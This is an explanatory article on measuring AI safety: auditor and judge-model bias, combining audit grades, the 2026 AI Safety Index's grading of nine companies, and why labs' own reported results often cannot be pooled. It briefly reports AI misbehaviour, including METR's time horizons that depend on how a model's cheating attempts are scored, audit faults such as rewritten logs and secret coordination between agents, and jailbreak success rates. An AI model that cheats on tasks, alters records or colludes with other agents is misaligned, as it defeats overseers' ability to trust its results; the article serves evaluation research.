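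For graded answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", psychologists use a version of the model called many-facet Rasch measurement. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to language models that rate how hateful social media comments are:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = comment − question − rater − step k

Here pₖ is the probability of choosing answer k, where higher answers mean more hateful. The other terms are the comment's hatefulness, the question's difficulty, the rater's reluctance to call comments hateful and the extra threshold for that answer. Across 33 models, reluctance correlated at 0.52 with general ability. Upgrading the judge may therefore change scores even if the systems being evaluated have not changed.

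### When no two auditors share a system

Suppose instead that the strict auditor tests only A and gives it 50, the middle auditor tests only B and gives it 70, and the lenient auditor tests only C and gives it 90. At least two explanations fit these scores exactly:

| | System A | System B | System C | Auditor effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | −30, 0, +30 |
| Explanation 2 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 0, 0, 0 |

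The systems rank in opposite orders under the two explanations. Running each audit a thousand times would not show which explanation is right, because both would still fit the results. The same problem arises when each laboratory tests only its own model.

Economists have the same problem when they separate the effects of teachers and students. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, treat the data as a network with a line joining each teacher to each student they taught. The effects can be estimated on one scale only if the network is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any member to any other. For audits, the lines join auditors to the systems they tested. If the network falls into separate parts, each part has its own zero point. Comparisons within a part remain valid, as Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains, but comparisons between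 parts are ambiguous.

Software may still print a single ranking, because an analyst can join the parts by assuming, for example, that the systems in each part are equally safe on average. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that such assumptions are always somewhat arbitrary and will favour some candidates over others. He advises analysts to check the connections while ratings are still coming in, so they can ask for more if needed.

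A network can also be connected by only a few links, which makes its estimates less precise. In the first example, the gap between A and C depends on four scores. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the gap has a standard error of 6, compared with 4.2 if one auditor had tested both. In a weakly connected network of teachers in North Carolina, Jochmans and Weidner found that the usual standard errors were about 40% too small on average and that the teachers appeared to differ more than they did. Partial pooling can make such estimates more stable. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) develops a partial pooling method for networks with few links, but it also assumes that the network is connected.

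If most systems can have only one audit, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters also score a common set of cases. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (2000) examined such a plan for raters of a spoken English test. For judge models, the common cases could be recorded transcripts. Auditors would need a common live system, because their skill lies in getting it to fail. An abliterated model, whose refusals have been removed, would be a poor choice because it would score near zero with almost any auditor, making a weak auditor look as demanding as a strong one.

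### When the auditor's effect depends on the system

The model fits the five scores in the first example perfectly only because it has five free values. A sixth score would test the model, which predicts that the middle auditor would give A a score of 80. If the score were 60 instead, the middle auditor would place A ten points below B, although the strict auditor placed A ten points above B.

With one score per pairing, an analyst can't tell whether this conflict reflects an interaction or chance. Repeating the audits with the same auditors would show how much scores vary by chance. If the conflict persists, the two auditors are probably finding different kinds of failure, and A and B have no single ranking.

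Gautam and colleagues' results point to an interaction of this kind, since a stronger auditor has little room to lower a score already near zero. Yet their variance analysis includes only separate effects for target, auditor and judge, so any interaction ends up in the unexplained remainder. One economical remedy is to add a single coefficient b:

score = system + evaluator + b × system × evaluator

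For one sign of b, a stricter auditor takes more points from a safe system than from an unsafe one. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) studies this form for workers and firms and proves that it also requires a connected network.

Other interactions are less regular. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the gap between the models' ratings and people's varied with the survey question and the group a comment targeted. The strictness of the judges in the nine-language tests also varied by language. A single correction for each judge would remove none of these differences.

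### Mean, weighted sum, product or minimum

A reader who cannot adjust for the auditor may at least want to know how good the audit was. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- Principal: who controls and pays the auditor.
- Substrate: how much technology, such as the model family, the auditor shares with the audited system.
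- Evidence: who could have altered the records unnoticed.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to exploit only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor built on the same model is likely to miss what that model misses, and altered records can support any conclusion.

They compared this rule with others in a mathematical model. An audit's chance of exposing a fault is the chance that the auditor catches it times the chance that the auditor reports it, or zero if the records contain no trace of it. Two of the model's four classes of fault, rewritten logs and secret coordination between agents, leave no trace unless the records are tamper-evident. The last column below gives the chance for the class of fault the audit is least likely to expose. The weighted sum gives the principal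 a weight of 50%, the substrate 30% and the evidence 20%.

| Audit | Grades | Mean | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, secured records | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 2.0 | 9 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 2.6 | 9 | 1 | 0% |
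| External firm, separate technology, secured records | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 18 | 2 | 77.3% |

The weighted sum ranks the regulator's auditor first, although that audit would never expose a rewritten log. With every rule rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean overestimated the worst-case result in 92.2% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, the weighted sum in 90.6%, the minimum in 26.6% and the product in 15.6%. The product underestimated the worst-case result more often than the minimum did, in 34.4% of combinations against 23.4%.

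Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that these percentages come from chosen parameters, not real audits. The case against averaging is also partly built into the model, which multiplies probabilities and sets some to zero, so one weak grade always lowers the result. The rules ranked audits by their worst case almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 for the mean, 0.69 for the minimum and 0.71 for the product. If self-reviewing teams report 20% of what they catch instead of nothing, the mean ranks audits better than the minimum, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.58 respectively.

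The minimum has its own weaknesses. It discards information, so the second and third audits in the table both get a 1, as would an audit with grades of 1, 1 and 1. It is also sensitive to a single mistake. If a clerk wrongly enters 0 for one grade of a perfect audit, the minimum falls from 3 to 0, but the mean falls only to 2. And if the components are measured scores, the lowest one is low partly by chance. With three equally good components and a standard error of 3 points each, the lowest score will on average be 2.5 points too low. With ten components it will be 4.6 points too low, so a more thorough assessment makes the same organisation look worse.

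The rule for combining results should depend on how the parts relate. A minimum suits safeguards that must all hold, provided the grades are accurate and mean the same thing on each scale. A mean suits repeated measurements of one quantity that differ by chance. Neither suits a search for hidden faults, where one confirmed discovery is enough to show that a fault exists. The hidden objective in the auditing game would have been just as real if only one of the four teams had found it. Such a finding needs confirmation, because otherwise a single false alarm would decide the result.

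### Agreement among judges with shared faults

Evaluators often respond to doubts about one judge model by using several and taking a majority vote. This works well if the judges err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. By the same correction as for repeated attempts at one hacking task, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

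n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the questions right, and its best member alone got 71.8%.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The task was not a safety test, and two thirds of the questions were ones on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, so judges may share fewer errors on clear safety violations.

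The correlation between pairs of judges also doesn't determine how many failures a panel will miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe two statistical models in which a single reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two reviewers is about 0.44. All nine reviewers on a panel miss the same 4.6% of faults in the first model, but only 0.9% in the second. In the first, some faults can't be spotted by any reviewer of that kind, so adding more of those reviewers doesn't help catch them. In the second, faults vary in how hard they are to spot, but none is impossible, so adding reviewers still helps. An evaluator can distinguish the two only by counting how often three or more judges miss the same known fault.

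High agreement is easy to reach when failures are rare. If 95% of responses are safe, two judges that pass everything agree every time and miss every failure. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small pilot with 54 model outputs, in which a judge model matched Reynolds's labels 66.7% to 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label. But it matched none of his labels on the outputs he had marked as risky. He also tested three judges with two sets of instructions, and no combination identified more than two of the eleven outputs he had marked as partial successes. His labels were provisional and nobody else had checked them, so some of the disagreements may be his errors.

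An overlapping design can't reveal a fault that all the evaluators share, and neither could the comparison of scores in the 2024 pilot. If every judge overlooks the same kind of failure, all the systems look safer than they are. Testing the judges on recorded transcripts with planted failures would expose the fault.

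## The AI Safety Index: seven reviewers grade nine companies

Some safety questions are about a company rather than its models, such as whether employees can safely report a danger or who has the power to stop a release. A fixed test can't answer these, so people have to read the evidence and judge it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies for it.

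| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
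| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff first collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, benchmark scores, whistleblowing policies and lobbying. Each indicator belongs to one of the six domains in the table. The evidence came from public material up to 3 June 2026 and from a 35-question survey of the companies.

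The staff sent the evidence to the reviewers without scoring the indicators. The reviewers then gave each company one letter grade per domain. Each letter has a short description. In risk assessment, for example, a B means robust assessments with limited external review, and an F means no credible assessment. Each reviewer decided how much to weigh each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

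The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average over reviewers, and its overall score is the average over the six domains. The institute mentions no weights for the domains, so governance, with four indicators, apparently counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

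The last step turns the score back into a letter, and the overall grades fit a rule of always rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 below a B-, but it becomes a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Two of the main findings therefore depend on the rounding: no company did better than a C+, and three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. eWeek used the first as a headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table of results but as a C+ in the text above it.

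The steps between letter grades are also uneven. Most are 0.3 or 0.4, but the step from F to D- is 0.7, so a reviewer's choice between those two grades affects the score about twice as much as a choice between a C and a C+.

### Disagreement among the reviewers

The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential and doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. A domain score of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who all chose a C, or from two who chose an A and two who chose an F. In the second case, a reader would want to know why the panel was so split. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for reviewers to be blunt, but the institute could publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

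The reviewers' comments show that they disagreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Comparing Chinese and American companies was also difficult, because American companies often make voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese ones mostly follow laws, technical standards and drafts of future rules. The institute gave the reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules and let them decide how much credit to give a company for following them.

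If every reviewer of a domain graded all nine companies, as the procedure suggests, differences in strictness barely affect the ranking within that domain. Comparisons between domains are less reliable because the reviewers were not always the same. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain. Stricter reviewers could explain part of that result, but they would have to be much stricter to account for six Fs out of nine grades.

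Small gaps in the overall score mean very little. If one of five reviewers grading a domain raised a company from C to C+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 / (5 × 6), or 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Missing evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five companies that answered received the five highest scores.

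Careful companies may be more willing to answer the institute's survey, but answering can also raise a grade. Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute unpublished details of their whistleblowing policies. A company that had an equally good unpublished policy but did not answer the survey would have got no credit for it. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

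Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is whether a company has endorsed a statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. These two indicators therefore partly measure cooperation with the institute. A company could have good reasons to refuse either request, but the domain grade doesn't distinguish those refusals from a failure to report incidents.

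Evidence is also missing for companies that did answer. The current-harms domain uses four collections of benchmark results, and Meta's new model, Muse Spark, has no result in any of them. Meta's D- must therefore come from the domain's other five indicators, which cover topics such as privacy, watermarking and safety incidents. Z.ai's C- in the same domain also reflects benchmark results, so the two grades are based on different evidence.

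Some of the benchmark results look faulty. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests, including BBQ, the bias test that Gringras used with his scaffolds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a BBQ accuracy of 0.00. Guessing among BBQ's three answer choices would get about a third of the questions right, so a parsing error is more likely than the model getting every question wrong. Gemini's HELM average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70.

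Mistral's model also did worse than guessing on BBQ, with 0.14, but its HELM average of 0.67 includes that result. Without it, the average would be about 0.80. Gemini's average on AIR-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, is 0.77, which is lower than all four of its component scores (0.81 to 0.85). Readers can find these problems only because the institute published the component scores, and nobody can know whether the reviewers noticed them.

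### Military use at Anthropic

Anthropic has the best grade for current harms, a B-, but drew sharp criticism for military use, one of the nine indicators in that domain. According to press reports the institute cites, its model Claude was part of a military targeting system and may have played a role in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed at least 175 people, mostly young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved, and the US military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence. Anthropic had also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its standing as a supplier as a result.

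The reviewers gave no grade for this indicator, so readers can't tell how much it counted, but a rough calculation shows that it could have had little effect. If all nine indicators counted equally, and Anthropic got a B on eight and an F on military use, the F would lower the domain score by 0.33 and the overall score by 0.06. If one reviewer out of five had found the matter grave enough to give Anthropic an F instead of a B for the whole domain, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.10.

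The panel may also have applied the indicator unevenly. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral work with armed forces too, but the institute reports that the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. If they marked down only Anthropic for such work, the current-harms grades are not fully comparable across companies. A separate grade for the indicator would have required the reviewers to judge all nine companies on it.

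### Other ways to combine the domains

The published ranking gives the domains equal weight. The institute doesn't publish the unrounded domain scores, so an outsider who wants to try other rules has to start from the domain letter grades. In the table below, the third column recalculates the equal-weight average from the numerical values of those grades. The fourth weights each domain by its number of indicators, the fifth uses only the lowest domain grade, and the last leaves out the current harms domain.

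| Company | Published score | Equal weights | By number of indicators | Worst domain | Without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.68 | D+ | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.19 | D+ | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.10 | D | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.06 | F | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | F | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.84 | F | 0.48 |
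| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.49 | F | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.36 | F | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 | F | 0.14 |

The equal-weight averages are all lower than the published scores, which suggests that the domain letters were also rounded down. The companies rank in the same order on both measures, except for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Their letters differ only in governance, where Alibaba Cloud is ahead, yet Z.ai has the higher published score. Z.ai's advantage must come from differences too small to change a letter.

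Removing any single domain doesn't change the first four places, because in every domain Anthropic's grade matches or beats OpenAI's, OpenAI's matches or beats Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's beats Meta's. OpenAI leads narrowly in risk assessment, where the top three companies all have a C+. But its lead is at most 0.4 points, so risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first.

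Meta's fourth place is easier to overturn. Z.ai has a better grade for current harms and would overtake Meta if that domain had enough weight. The threshold is somewhere between 38% and 49%, depending on the unrounded scores. A buyer who cares mainly about the products on sale today might well give current harms that much weight.

The worst-domain rule, which Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed for audits, scores each company by its lowest domain grade. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first, Google DeepMind is third and the other six tie at F. Every company gets its lowest or joint lowest grade in existential safety, so the rule ranks companies on that domain's four indicators and ignores the other 33. It suits readers who believe that nothing else can make up for the lack of a plan to control very advanced AI. For other readers, it discards nearly everything the reviewers learned,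 including the difference between Meta and Mistral.

Leaving out current harms would probably move xAI from seventh place to fifth. The uncertainty arises because an F can stand for any score from 0 to almost 0.7. The published totals imply that xAI would pass Z.ai if xAI's current-harms score was below about 0.3 and stay behind if it was above about 0.6. DeepSeek and Mistral would also tie for last place, based on the letter grades. Removing any other domain changes little, although Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie if governance is left out.

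### The case for a single public grade

The Future of Life Institute explains in its two-page summary that it publishes grades because competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety. The index is meant to counter this by making companies' practices "visible and comparable" and creating "reputational pressure". Few people would read all 333 entries for nine companies and 37 indicators, but a letter grade is short enough for a headline.

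There is good evidence that people read the index. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, Nature and Reuters among the outlets that covered the previous edition. The grades also make it easy to write stories about winners and losers. The institute's announcement of its July 2025 edition, Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, led with a change of rank. Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, covered the next edition and reported "some of the worst grades possible".

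The second advantage is comparison over time. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute kept 35 of its indicators and most of its panel to allow such comparisons. But it added two indicators, military use and safety incidents, to the current harms domain. Without that domain, xAI would probably be fifth. Its F reflects real harm, because its image generator had produced millions of sexualized images, some of them of children, but some of its fall may come from the new indicators. Small grade changes deserve even less attention. For example, OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score 0.02 below the cutoff.

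A stable grade can also hide a change. Anthropic got a C+ in both editions, although between them it replaced a unilateral commitment to pause development with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade of the nine companies.

It is much harder to establish whether the pressure works. Meta published a fuller safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union gave it another reason to do so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed to developments in the opposite direction. xAI stopped answering the survey, after answering it for every earlier edition in which it took part. Public grades may also push companies towards whatever raises a grade with the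 least effort. The institute's website lists improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Such a policy is useful, but at Meta the reviewers found a reasonable policy alongside active efforts to suppress dissent.

The institute publishes the domain grades and more than 80 pages of evidence along with the overall letter grade. A single grade does less harm when the details are easy to find and decision-makers use them.

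### Does the framework suit Mistral?

Mistral, the French company in last place, could object that the framework doesn't suit its approach. It did not answer the survey, but the institute quotes public statements by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that suggest this objection. He calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" that help large companies shut out smaller competitors, and he has said that how customers deploy Mistral's models is not the company's business. Mistral also publishes the files of its most advanced models so that customers can run them on their own computers.

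A company with these views will do badly on several indicators however competently it carries out its plans. It will not publish a strategy against a danger it considers exaggerated. It can't keep safeguards in place on a model that anyone can download and modify, which counts against it in the index, although the same openness helps it on privacy. The choice of indicators is therefore partly a judgement about which risks are real. The institute makes that judgement openly, but a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the overall grade.

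But the objection can't explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral would still come last if we left out existential safety, where the disagreement is greatest, even allowing for rounding. Its model also has the worst average in all four benchmark collections, only one of which is affected by the suspicious BBQ score. A company doesn't need any particular view about superintelligence to make its model refuse to help with fraud, and an open approach doesn't prevent it from protecting whistleblowers either.

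### Grading a company and grading a model

MLCommons' AILuminate, the benchmark from Messing's study of judge models, grades models rather than companies, based on measured violations in each hazard category. An evaluator can repeat the test, calculate the sampling error and see which hazard caused a low grade. The grade still depends on the judge model, as Messing found, and it does not show whether a company would delay a dangerous release.

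In the AI Safety Index, a company's model can score well on safety benchmarks while the company gets a low grade from the reviewers. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest average on HELM Safety, 0.98, and Z.ai's had the highest on AIR-Bench, 0.94, but both companies received an overall grade of D-. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok had identical averages on three of the four benchmark collections, and Grok did better on the fourth. The reviewers still gave Google a C for current harms and xAI an F, apparently mainly because of what people had done with Grok's image generator, whose images those benchmarks did not cover.

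A measured grade can support the claim that one model breaks certain rules less often than another under the test's conditions. If the test resembles the work, such a grade is a better guide than the index for a business choosing a model for its help desk. The index supports the broader but weaker claim that a panel of experts found one company's documented conduct better than another's. A regulator can use it to conclude that Mistral needs closer attention than Anthropic, but not to rank Z.ai against Alibaba Cloud or to conclude that a product from a company with a C+ is safer than one from a company with a C.

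## Laboratories' own results placed side by side

The AI Safety Index can compare nine companies because one panel graded them all. Companies also publish results from their own tests when they release a model, and readers often put these next to a competitor's results in one table. Some of these results should not be averaged because they measure different things. A random-effects model can't solve this problem, because it assumes a single quantity that varies between units. Its average and its τ are meaningless if one company reports its model's knowledge and another reports its model's refusals.

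An analyst who wants to pool two results should first check four conditions:

- Construct: both tests measure the same property of the system.
- Denominator: both rates are shares of the same kind of total, such as all questions or only valid answers.
- Scoring rule: both tests would give the same response the same score.
- Elicitation: both evaluators gave the model comparable prompts, tools and numbers of attempts.

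Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) followed a similar policy in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They did not pool effects across incompatible outcomes, and they avoided comparing numbers from different papers if a difference in method had changed the quantity being estimated.

They give jailbreaks as one example, because the success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

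1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gives in to 5% of single attempts would give in to 40% of attackers who try ten times. Two laboratories could therefore report 5% and 40% for the same model without either making a mistake. (Repeated attempts usually resemble one another, so the real figure for ten attempts would probably be lower than 40%.)

### Before and after safeguards

Pre-mitigation tests measure what a model could do without its safeguards, for example whether it knows how to make a chemical weapon, and post-mitigation tests measure whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two. OpenAI published both for its model o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but gave no post-mitigation results, while Google gave only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek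 reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the findings may not describe what the companies report today.

The researchers then measured both properties in four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. They also rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

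| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

o1 and Gemini both have compliance rates below 15%, and o1's knowledge score is above 70%. If OpenAI had published only the knowledge score for o1 and Google only the compliance rate for Gemini, a table of the two results would make Gemini look far safer, but most of the gap would come from the choice of test.

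Readers need both columns to compare the models. GPT-4o complied far more often than o1, despite their similar knowledge scores. The compliance rates don't distinguish o1 from Gemini, although an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would reach a more knowledgeable model. Averaging the columns would hide such differences, because a knowledgeable model that refuses and an ignorant model that complies could get the same average.

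### Two valid answers out of 1,000

Results can also differ in their denominators, even on a single benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the September 2026 audit that the earlier RedSage-Bench scores came from, covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. In one CTI-Bench task, the model has to identify the kind of weakness behind a security flaw. The benchmark's software divides the number of correct answers by the number of answers it can read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct, so Gemma-4 scored 100%.

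If we divide by all 1,000 questions instead, the score is 0.2%. In general,

correct / total = (valid / total) × (correct / valid)

so the two denominators give similar scores only if nearly all answers are valid. Neither score is a good estimate here. If we treat the 998 unreadable answers as unknown, the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%. The auditors ran the model again with standardised software, and it scored 70.9%.

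Gemma-4 had also scored 9.5% on another benchmark, SecEval, partly because the instructions led it to choose only one option on questions with several correct answers. With the standardised software it scored 78.3%. Its CTI-Bench score was originally 90.5 points above its SecEval score, but was 7.4 points below it after correction.

Getting from 100% to 0.2% required only the stored answers, but getting to 70.9% required new ones. The auditors call the first correction re-scoring and the second re-generation. When pooling results, an analyst with the stored responses can correct a mismatch in the denominator or the scoring rule. If the elicitation differed, somebody has to run the model again. If the constructs differed, for example because one test measured knowledge and another measured refusal, neither correction helps.

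Unreadable responses can distort a safety test in the same way. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests, can't read 300 of the responses and finds 14 unsafe ones among the other 700. The unsafe rate is 2% of the readable responses and 1.4% of all responses. The true rate across all responses could be as high as 31.4% if every unreadable response was unsafe.

Some of the audit's other errors had nothing to do with the models' ability. SecEval's software limits answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the Microsoft service that ran GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages happened to match some correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

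Errors like these also changed the rankings. After standardisation, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Changing how the software extracts an answer moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. The standardised scores also depend on debatable choices, such as using the same judge model throughout, and the auditors present their software as a diagnostic tool rather than a universally correct evaluator.

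### Three time horizons for one model

Even a single evaluator's results can be impossible to average if the scoring rule changes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

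Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts 50% success, can change by a much larger factor. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot.

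METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, although all three figures come from the same evaluator and describe the same model. Their average, about 117 hours, would be useless. METR does not consider the June figures robust. Counting cheating as failure shows how much work the model can do by permitted means. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated makes sense only if they would otherwise have succeeded about as often as the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. A competitor's time horizon is not comparable with any of these figures unless the reader knows how its evaluator treated cheating.

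### Trials, tools and missing tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that many companies have used to advertise coding ability. Anthropic changed its method with nearly every release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it used 489 of the tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 trials with reasoning turned on for Opus 4.6, and five trials at maximum reasoning effort for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged four trials. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects and runs benchmarks, attributes the missing tasks for two of the OpenAI models to infrastructure problems.

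These differences don't matter equally. Averaging 25 trials instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't change its expected value. The missing tasks can have only a limited effect. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would solve between 76.3% and 80.9% of all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. The effect of different tools or reasoning settings can't be bounded this way. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

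The number of attempts changes the expected score if the evaluator takes a majority vote instead of an average. OpenAI reported majority-vote scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 64 attempts for o1 and from eight for o3. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt and gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails. Its expected average score is 60% for any number of attempts, but the majority vote of nine attempts is right 73% of the time. A table that lists both kinds of score under "accuracy" compares different quantities.

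### A benchmark on which the set-ups agree

Differences in method do not always make results incomparable. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it and found that they differed in their instructions, system messages and default temperatures, which ranged from 0 to 1. Even so, the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs.

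Epoch also tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the match with independent runs, because a score from a single pass through the questions has a standard error of about 3 points by Miller's formula, so a real effect of several points could easily go unnoticed.

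GPQA Diamond is probably easy to reproduce because the model needs no tools and only has to choose a letter. An analyst could reasonably pool several parties' results on it for the same model. But a faulty service can distort results even on a simple test. When Epoch ran open models through different providers, some providers cut answers off early. The reasoning setting never reached one provider, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels. On a test of customer-service agents, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference in scores between its own interface and the standard one.

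The right denominator can also depend on the question. In its comparison of providers, Epoch counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, because it also wanted to measure how reliable the service was. For the scores on its public benchmark page, it normally makes sure no errors remain. Pooling the two sets of results would mix service quality with model ability.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

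In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models rather than the complete products customers use.

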